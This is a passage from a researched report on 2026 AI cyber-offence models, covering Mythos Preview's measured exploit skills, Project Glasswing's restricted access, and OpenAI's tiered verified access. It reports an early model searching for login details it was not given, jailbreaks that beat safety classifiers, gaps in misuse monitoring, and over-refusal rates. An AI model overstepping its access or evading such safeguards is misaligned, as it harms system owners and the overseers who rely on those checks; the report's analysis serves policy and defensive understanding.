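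It is hard to say how far above the earlier trend the two models were. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a tight computing limit. AISI had no tasks long enough to show where the model would begin to fail. It also did not know whether the two models marked a faster trend or a single jump.

### A clear gain in exploits, a doubtful one in discovery

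Epoch AI tried to measure the jump by combining about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index and comparing each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Mythos Preview was above the trend even at the low end of its interval. The size of its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain because their intervals overlap, but Epoch AI also found a large gap on the newest and hardest exploit tests.

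Epoch AI had no comparable evidence for the discovery of flaws. The best models had nearly solved every public test it knew of for finding flaws in source code. The surge in discoveries by Anthropic's partners was not conclusive either, since their free use of the model may explain it. Epoch AI thought that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the practical gain from Mythos Preview was fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. This could still matter a great deal, because people have to check every report.

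Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the surge in flaws found in Firefox to more capable models and better software for directing them and filtering their reports. Mozilla's engineers built that software around Opus 4.6, which was already finding many unknown flaws, then switched to Mythos Preview. They found that the newer model was better at identifying flaws, demonstrating them and explaining their effects.

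Mozilla did not publish a test of both models on the same code with the same budget, so its experience suggests that discovery improved but doesn't establish by how much. Mozilla also reported flaws that the model had failed to turn into an escape from the browser's sandbox. The logs contained many attempts to escape by a route that Mozilla had closed in an earlier redesign. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, Mozilla considered the model as capable as the world's best security researchers but had seen no bug that an elite human could not have found.

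### Could small, cheap models do the same?

Some sceptics argued that much of this ability was already available to anyone. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code, and asked small, cheap models to assess it. Fort works for AISLE, which has a commercial interest in showing that the system matters more than the model, because its own system for finding and fixing flaws can run on any developer's models.

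All eight models found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers, that had been one of Anthropic's most striking examples. The smallest model used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text. The old OpenBSD flaw was harder: GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning behind it, but Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, described the code as robust. Fort concluded that no single model was best at security and that ability varied unpredictably from task to task.

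The obvious objection is that Fort had done the searching for the models. In the hotel example, this is like showing someone the page of the booking program with the missing check and asking whether anything is wrong. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort had acknowledged this limit and argued that a well-designed system could narrow down where to look.

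A more serious problem emerged when a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, three times each, and published the results two days after Anthropic's announcement. The models found the flaw in the original code in all 18 runs, but they also reported one in the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable would have passed Fort's first test, so most of these models may have passed it without understanding the flaw.

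AISLE's earlier work is better evidence for its case. Since mid-2025 it had used a range of models to find more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders had confirmed, including all 12 in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported in June that AISLE had also found 6 of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl. AISLE made these discoveries in complete programs, and they show that a good system could find serious flaws without Mythos Preview.

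Anthropic hardly disputed this. Carlini and colleagues said that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities "almost everywhere we looked", and advised defenders to start with it immediately.

The disagreement is narrower for exploits. The small models could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none came up with the decisive step in Mythos Preview's exploit. Several proposed alternatives that Fort did not test. Fort accepted that Mythos-class models probably had an advantage here, but expected it to shrink if the other models could use tools.

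flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* went further and argued that Opus 4.6 could reproduce the exploit in four hours. The post acknowledged that Carlini had confirmed Mythos Preview as the finder. By then the flaw was public, though, and reproducing a result that someone has announced is easier than being the first to achieve it.

Later measurements suggest that Mythos Preview's advantage was real but temporary. AISI tested an open-weight model that roughly matched Opus 4.6 on puzzles and the older Opus 4.5 on ranges. AISI estimated that this model was four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

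### One flaw in curl

The data-transfer tool curl, which runs on billions of devices, was one of the hardest tests of finding vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Instead, someone who already had access used the model to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the project a report on 6 May.

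The report called five vulnerabilities "confirmed", but after several hours of checking, the curl team was left with only the low-severity flaw. Epoch AI counted the other four as false alarms. Three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug with no effect on security. Stenberg concluded on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the hype had been "primarily marketing", although he praised the report's descriptions of about twenty other bugs.

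He also cautioned that this was a single project, and that other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Those tools had easier bugs to find.

But curl still had many vulnerabilities. By late May, Stenberg expected about thirty to be published for the year by the end of June, and in November reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 81 had been confirmed in 2026. The scan had evidently missed many flaws, which weakens the excuse that there was almost nothing left to find.

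It is still unclear how much of this was due to the model. Stenberg did not report how much computing the scan had used, and Anthropic's search of OpenBSD had needed a thousand runs. The result is good evidence that one pass by Mythos Preview can miss flaws in a program, but weaker evidence that the model was no better than older ones, because nobody gave an older model the same task at the same time.

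In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 more vulnerability reports. Stenberg did not know which model had produced them. The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 of the reports as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the fix suggested in the last report would have created the vulnerability it described.

Curl's maintainers had by then raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains part of the low rate. The low rate is still a useful check on the 94.2% that Anthropic's reviewers had confirmed. Those firms assessed whether a bug was real, while curl's maintainers also assess whether it puts anyone at risk.

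### Firefox with its defences removed

Anthropic's best-known number for Mythos Preview, 181 successful exploits of Firefox flaws, counts repeated attempts at the same task. None of the exploits would have worked on an ordinary user's browser, because the test, like the later one for Opus 5, left out some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox. Anthropic had been open about this since its earlier work with Opus 4.6. Schneier's description of the exploits as 181 "usable attacks" is therefore misleading.

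The researchers started the model from 50 groups of known crashes, five times each, but almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. When they removed those two and ran the test again, the rate of complete exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that gives the values from the system card's charts. Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws in all, and Opus 4.6 could exploit one.

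Anthropic responded in May, using tests that outside academics had designed. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In both, the tester gives the model a known flaw and asks for a working exploit, so neither measures the ability to find flaws.

| Test | Defences | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
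| Firefox, all flaws | Browser sandbox absent | 0.8% of attempts | 72.4% of attempts |
| Firefox, without the two most useful flaws | Browser sandbox absent | About 0% | 4.4% |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in the engine behind Chrome | The engine's own sandbox on | 0 flaws | 21 flaws |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws in various programs | Optional defences off | 15 flaws | 157 flaws |

ExploitBench is the best answer to the criticism, because it comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, and it leaves an important defence switched on. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the researchers checked the results and the records of each attempt. One of them, Seunghyun Lee, had earlier discussed a difficult plan for one of these exploits with another expert and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan without a published description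 of it.

Success on ExploitBench is roughly equal to controlling one browser tab. To take over the computer through its browser, an attacker would still have to escape from the outer sandbox. Mozilla likewise says that attackers usually need several highly severe bugs to compromise Firefox. It gives a bug that rating when it could plausibly be exploited, generally without building an exploit to check.

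Anthropic's main evidence for its claim to have broken through every layer was therefore the exploit that combined four flaws, and in April the company could not show anyone the details. The tests from May make the claim more believable but do not confirm it.

### Scarce computing power, or marketing

Other criticism concerned Anthropic's motives for restricting access. *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*, an online summary, cites the Financial Times as reporting that a shortage of computing power was delaying a wider release. If so, Anthropic would have had to limit access even if it had thought the model harmless, and the restriction would be weak evidence that the model was dangerous.

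Anthropic gave another reason. Carlini and colleagues said that the company first needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous answers, and planned to test them on a less risky Opus model. Both explanations may be true, since a company short of computing power would have less to lose by waiting. But the evidence for the shortage is second-hand, and it does not show that the shortage was the deciding reason.

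The accusation that the announcement was marketing has more support. Tom's Hardware described it as one of a series of alarming publications from Anthropic and recalled OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, still worked there. In 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had accused Anthropic of wanting to appear to be the only company fit to develop AI. The Decoder also reported accusations of fearmongering. Anthropic clearly gained attention from the launch, and it chose which findings to showcase.

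A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Outsiders could say little about how dangerous GPT-2 was in 2019. AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview in 2026 and found a clear improvement over earlier models, and Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were more than hype. Epoch AI thought that if they became widely available, people would have to fix software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

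It is harder to settle whether the danger justified keeping the model from the public. Critics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests, and that OpenAI had launched it without any cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI attributed the similar results to the early version and to tests that were too easy, and found GPT-5.5 much weaker at building exploits. GPT-5.5's launch is therefore some evidence that a model with strong cyber skills can be released without immediate disaster, but weaker evidence that this holds for a model as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview.

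## April to June 2026: Project Glasswing and access by invitation

Project Glasswing is the programme through which Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it selected. It started on 7 April 2026 with about 50 members and grew to about 200 in June. It is named after a butterfly whose transparent wings make it hard to see, a comparison to old software flaws that go unnoticed.

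### The leak in March

The public learned of the model twelve days early. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, found close to 3,000 unpublished files there. Many were discarded images and logos, but a few looked like private documents. The software behind Anthropic's blog made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the store after Fortune alerted the company.

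The leak exposed documents but not the model. It was embarrassing for Anthropic, which was about to ask for trust in its handling of a dangerous tool, but it also showed what the company had intended before anyone could criticise the release. In the draft, Anthropic already planned to give organisations early access as a head start against "the impending wave of AI-driven exploits". It also wrote that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic therefore did not invent the safety argument later to excuse a shortage of computing power, though the draft does not show which reason mattered more.

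### Members, money and terms

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch post, named eleven outside partners. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some press reports counted only about 40 members in all, apparently because reporters overlooked the distinction between the two groups.

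Anthropic wanted members whose systems make up a large part of what attackers around the world can reach. It published no detailed criteria. Maintainers of open-source software could ask for access through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source, but the post described no way for other companies to apply. Some partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement.

The terms limited members to defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to search code for vulnerabilities, test compiled programs without their source code, secure the computers and devices on their networks, and carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks authorised by a system's owner. They could examine open-source software as well as their own.

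Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Divided equally among 50 members, the credits would come to $2 million each, enough for about a hundred searches as large as the one Anthropic had run on OpenBSD. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote, so reading ten million tokens and writing one million would cost $375.

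The company also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits for using the model were worth 25 times as much as these donations, which were meant to help maintainers cope with the results. Anthropic provided the credits as computing time rather than cash, and they introduced large customers to a product that they would later have to pay for. Members could buy it directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all launch partners.

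### Monitoring without blocking

Anthropic said in the system card that it would watch for misuse with probes, small classifiers that read signals inside the model as it works. The probes looked for three kinds of activity. For Glasswing members, they flagged the activity but did not stop the exchange.

| Activity | Anthropic's example | Glasswing members | Plan for models on general release |
|---|---|---|---|
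| Prohibited use, which is almost never harmless | Developing computer worms, programs that spread by themselves | Monitored, not blocked | Block |
| High-risk dual use, which is sometimes harmless but could do great damage | Developing exploits | Monitored, not blocked | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use, which is often harmless | Detecting vulnerabilities | Monitored, not blocked | No block announced |

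Anthropic left the blocks off because the release was very limited and trusted defenders needed these abilities. But without blocks, the company could respond to misuse only after the model had begun to help. The release's safety therefore depended mainly on whether Anthropic had chosen trustworthy members and whether those members controlled who used their accounts.

Members also had to guard against harmful actions by the model itself. Early versions had sometimes taken reckless shortcuts when Anthropic used them internally, such as searching for login details they had not been given. Anthropic had seen no equally severe cases in the final version, but it still urged members not to use the model where a reckless action could do hard-to-reverse damage.

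### The argument for a head start

Anthropic justifies this arrangement partly by arguing that cyber skill grows out of general ability at coding and reasoning. Other developers' models would therefore probably gain similar skills whether or not the developers aimed for them, and some developers might release such a model without adequate safeguards.

At that point, attackers could search the world's software for flaws as effectively as Anthropic had. The launch post claimed thousands of zero-days "in every major operating system and every major web browser". Critics attacked this combined claim, which came from Anthropic as well as from the press, although the technical post had kept its two parts separate. Anthropic thought that securing the world's systems might take years, while models would improve substantially within months. Defenders therefore needed to start fixing flaws before attackers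 had the same tool.

The last step in the argument is that the makers of the most widely used software should get access first. A flaw in an operating system exposes everyone who runs it, and one repair can protect them all once they install it.

The argument depends heavily on how soon rivals catch up. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The first members would then have had a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months.

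OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the early version of Mythos Preview on some tests. Models that anyone could download were further behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of exploit on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of twenty. But it completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Three months after Glasswing began, attackers without access to a closed model could sometimes complete an attack on a poorly defended network, although they still lacked Mythos Preview's skill at exploits.

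A head start also helps only if the flaws get fixed, and by June Anthropic was describing checking, reporting and fixing them as the bottleneck. If that is right, giving the model to more organisations does less good than helping those that already have it deal with the flaws it finds.

### The uninvited users

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, added that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic, which helped the others get in. The group had reportedly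 not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, the company had found no evidence that the activity had gone beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems. It does not appear to have published the outcome. Nothing in these reports suggests that the group copied the model's parameters. If the group did not, Anthropic could still cut off its access, which would not have been possible with an open-weight model.

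The episode exposed a gap in the monitoring. The probes looked for dangerous requests, so they would have flagged little from people who used someone else's access for ordinary tasks. In the statements the press quoted, Anthropic did not say whether it had noticed the group before journalists asked.

Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had obtained Mythos Preview before CISA, the US government's own cybersecurity agency, and questioned how well a limited release works. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people probably had access through the initial members, given the size of those companies' staffs. Lindner also said that China must already have the model if a random forum could get it. That is possible, but he offered no evidence, and a state would have had to gain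 access separately.

### Banks and countries left out

Several large American banks began testing the model in April, after the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the banks' chief executives about it. European banks could not do the same. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, wanted the European Commission and European governments to press Anthropic or the Trump administration for access, according to it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

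Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank argued that if attackers obtain a comparable model, defenders without one will be at a structural disadvantage, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. This reasoning supports Anthropic's case for giving defenders a head start, but it also counts against the company's choice of members, because a bank outside the programme faces the same future attackers with less preparation. Christine Lagarde, the central bank's president, had praised Anthropic in April for limiting access. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator can want few people to have the model and still want its own banks to be among them.

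The Next Web reported that Anthropic resisted wider distribution, arguing that it would turn the model into a weapon. However, the company made exceptions outside the United States. Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* noted that Japan had gained access while Europe remained excluded, which made it harder to explain Europe's exclusion simply as a limit on numbers.

Competitors saw an opportunity when Anthropic restricted access. Payment Expert (2026) reported that George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with national governments, then wrote to the European Commission. The French developer Mistral worked with the bank BNP Paribas on an alternative. On 14 July, Seers reported for Reuters in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that British banks still could not use the model, and that a government adviser saw this as a reason for Britain to build its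 own AI capabilities.

European banks could still use Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic itself recommended as a starting point, so the warning that they would be defenceless was too strong. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failures. They see dependence on foreign models as a danger that will grow as the models become more capable, but not yet as an immediate one. Still, while every bank benefits when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, banks also run a great deal of software they wrote themselves, which no outside supplier will search for flaws. The exclusion therefore put banks at a greater disadvantage than organisations that run mostly standard products.

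Anthropic also turned down a request connected with China. The New York Times reported in May that, at a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank had asked for access to Mythos. American officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the request and denied any link to the government.

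The refusal fits another aim in the launch post, where Anthropic listed China among the states whose hackers threaten infrastructure and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Anthropic was choosing members by their place in an international rivalry as well as by how many people depend on their software. If it had considered only the number of users, some Chinese companies would probably have qualified.

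### The expansion in June

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding "approximately 150 new organizations" to its roughly 50 initial partners. Some accounts mistook 150 for the new total. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) gives the combined figure.

The newcomers came from more than 15 countries and from industries with little representation in the first group, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations and governments rely on. According to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the newcomers included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

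Anthropic now explained more precisely how it chose members. Each new member maintained code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and for most members the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before receiving access. These two tests match those in the 2025 proposal for differential access.

Anthropic also planned to move its support gradually from finding flaws towards reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Many members were already using Mythos Preview to write fixes. Trusted security teams outside the programme could ask for the tools Anthropic had built to help members search for flaws faster. Other customers could use Claude Security, which scans code with the company's publicly available models.

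Even so, the programme was tiny compared with the need Anthropic described. The company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and the programme's two hundred members were at most about one in a thousand of these. Anthropic said it could not open the model to everyone until it had safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. A week later, it publicly released a version with added safeguards.

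### Whether one company should choose

OpenAI made the main objection to Glasswing while promoting a rival approach. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, OpenAI cyber researcher Fouad Matin said that every team needed the means to secure its systems and that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of security teams after verifying them. It had a commercial interest in the comparison. It also offered its most permissive model only to vetted organisations and researchers at first, but its scheme allowed small companies to apply, which Glasswing did not.

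People with no product to sell also worried about this imbalance. Brett Goldstein argued in the New York Times that Mythos put individuals and smaller teams at a disadvantage. Lindner expected AI-assisted attacks to hit smaller companies hardest because they would struggle to keep up.

Yet Lindner also gave the best reason to keep the group small, which was that each member Anthropic added made it more likely that the wrong person would get in. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would give attackers exploits for nearly all the world's software and cause "chaos". That prediction goes further than the published evidence, since outsiders had confirmed only a small part of what Anthropic claimed to have found. It is also an argument against general release, which Matin was not proposing.

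Monitoring is easier with 50 organisations than with 50,000, and keeping the group small allowed Anthropic to leave the blocks off. But the number of organisations is a poor measure of exposure when each may let hundreds of employees use the model. A programme that admitted five people from each of a thousand companies could have fewer users than Glasswing did and would help far more organisations defend themselves, though Anthropic would have to check many more applicants.

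Anthropic later went some way in this direction. In August it announced that more defenders would get access to its newer model Mythos 5, partly through security companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). It also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers and critical infrastructure, according to the same report. In October it opened its expanded verification programme and moved Glasswing's members to the highest level. Anthropic limits organisations at that level to 25 approved users each and requires background checks and company-controlled devices. It aims to decide on applications for the lowest level, which is also open to individuals, within two days.

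These changes help smaller defenders, but they do less to answer the complaint about who decides. Favouring widely used software was a reasonable start, because the benefits reach people who never use the model. However, that principle does not explain why one bank should be a launch partner while its foreign competitors wait, or who could overrule Anthropic if it chose badly. Anthropic wrote at the launch that an independent body of the kind Shevlane had suggested, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually be the right place for such work, but it kept making the decisions itself.

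The US government helps review applications for the highest level of access, which gives the process some public oversight, but only from one country. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models has become a privilege that the country that produces them can withdraw within days, even from allies. They advise countries without a leading developer to negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources regionally, and keep open-weight models as a partial substitute.

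## February to August 2026: OpenAI's access by verified identity

On 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and opened Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme it had promised in December. People could apply to join, and those who proved their identity could do security work that OpenAI's safeguards might otherwise interrupt. By August, OpenAI had added several tiers and three models trained to refuse less.

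### High as a precaution

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High, the lower of the two cyber thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that it was the first model that "hits" that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states more cautiously that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule this out.

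To decide whether a model counts as High, OpenAI looked at past attacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice. It chose a test for each skill and set a passing score. A model must pass all three tests to count as High, but passing does not prove that it is High, because the tests are easier than attacks on well-defended companies.

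GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a public test built from real flaws in web applications, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The clearest gain came on OpenAI's own cyber ranges, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. One success in 16 attempts was enough for a pass, so these results are better evidence of what the model could sometimes do than of how reliably it could do it.

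GPT-5.3-Codex also completed none of Irregular's CyScenarioBench scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as a "conservative deployment posture", which seems fair because the tests justified extra safeguards but did not show that GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out a whole attack on a well-protected company.

To meet the framework's requirements for High, OpenAI reported measures to protect the model's parameters from theft and several layers of protection against misuse. However, it said the framework was ambiguous about safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour during internal use, and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It had no robust test for that ability, and it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. The clarification may reflect OpenAI's original intent, but it narrowed the requirement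 just as a model first triggered the rule.

### What users met in February

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as stealing passwords, and added two safeguard classifiers. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower one sorted their contents into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. High-risk dual use included complex exploits, large-scale scanning and automated searches for vulnerabilities, all of which are also part of professional testers' work.

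Every logged-in user started with access to the model's advanced cyber abilities, but people who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep that access. Until they did, OpenAI could send their requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety*. The company expected very few users to need verification.

The system also stopped some people who were doing nothing wrong. In a test of deliberately difficult cases, the slower classifier caught 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. OpenAI accepted these false alarms so that it would miss fewer risky answers. Even so, red-teamers found jailbreaks that worked on every request in their test set, and the UK's AI Security Institute developed one of its own in about ten hours.

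Dual use makes the false alarms hard to avoid. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI therefore looked for information about the person as well as the request.

OpenAI let individuals verify their identity online, companies ask their OpenAI representative for access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models express interest in an invitation-only programme. It also set aside $10 million in usage credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Anthropic later offered Glasswing's members ten times as much.

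### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to Daybreak

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers for people willing to prove they worked in cyberdefence. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the highest tier was the only one with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a new version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI offered the model first to a limited number of vetted security suppliers, organisations and researchers.

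GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) said that the company had trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. In one example, GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards refused to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw. With trusted access, it wrote one for a test environment, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would use the exploit against a live system.

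Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* that OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in full in June. Daybreak is OpenAI's wider programme for defenders. On 10 August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Blue and Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI, 2026, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*). The table shows each tier's August models and the checks that applied by November.

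| Tier | Verification | Permitted work | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | An ordinary account | General programming, code review, threat modelling and fixing flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Identity check and a physical security key for individuals; a review, with a business check if requested, for organisations | Finding and ranking vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to attacks and testing fixes | GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer refusals |
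| Daybreak Red | Separate approval, stronger verification and tighter access controls, for organisations only | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development and advanced vulnerability research | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and general models with fewer refusals |

OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% in Blue. Blue therefore gives almost no help with this kind of work, because it removes blocks that OpenAI places around the model but leaves the refusals trained into it.

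These rates measure how readily a model complies more than how skilled it is, so Red members largely gained a model that would comply with more requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber did beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But within the standard step limit, GPT-5.6 Sol did best on ExploitBench, which leaves more defences switched on. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's sometimes shorter reports.

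Many defenders had wanted models that refused less often. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that several companies' leading models frequently refused their requests, and OpenAI said that researchers had complained about GPT-5.5-Cyber too. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High but not Critical, so it could release the model just days after delaying the more capable Astra.

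### Applying for access

By November, an individual applying for Blue had to be at least 18 and have a paid account. Applicants first registered two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key, and saved recovery keys. OpenAI then switched off password sign-in. Next, applicants went through an identity check run by Persona, an outside verification company. The check included a government identity document, and OpenAI also considered signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Passing these steps did not guarantee approval.

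Companies applied through an administrator, who might have to describe the organisation and the security work it planned. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona might then check the business before OpenAI decided whether the organisation was eligible. After OpenAI approved an organisation, the administrator still had to switch on access for particular people or projects.

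For Red, the administrator had to contact the company's OpenAI representative and get separate approval. OpenAI also required these companies to use single sign-on, a central login that the employer controls. In August, OpenAI had described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By November, individuals could not apply for Red, although OpenAI said some might have access as an exception. Governments had a separate route to access.

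### One compiled program at three tiers

Suppose a hotel chain has bought its booking program in compiled form, without the source code. A security analyst at the chain asks an OpenAI model to look for vulnerabilities in the program and prove that any it finds are real. OpenAI has not published this exact case, but its descriptions of the August tiers suggest what would happen.

At the standard tier, GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards would screen the request and might block it, even though the analyst means well. The analyst could still get help reviewing source code that the chain's own programmers wrote.

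With Blue, the same model would probably take the compiled program apart and report that it never checks the length of a guest's name. It might write a simple demonstration that crashes the program. It would almost certainly refuse to combine this flaw with others into an exploit that takes over the booking server.

With Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber would probably build that exploit and help test it. The terms would allow this only on systems the chain owns or has explicit permission to test. If the booking program runs on its maker's servers, the chain would need the maker's permission.

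In April, OpenAI presented the analysis of compiled programs as a new ability of GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most restricted model. In May, it listed the same work among the permitted uses of the ordinary GPT-5.5 for verified defenders. Researchers had proposed in 2025 that restrictions be loosened over time, but OpenAI loosened this one after only three weeks and did not explain what evidence had persuaded it.

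### Where OpenAI cannot see the use

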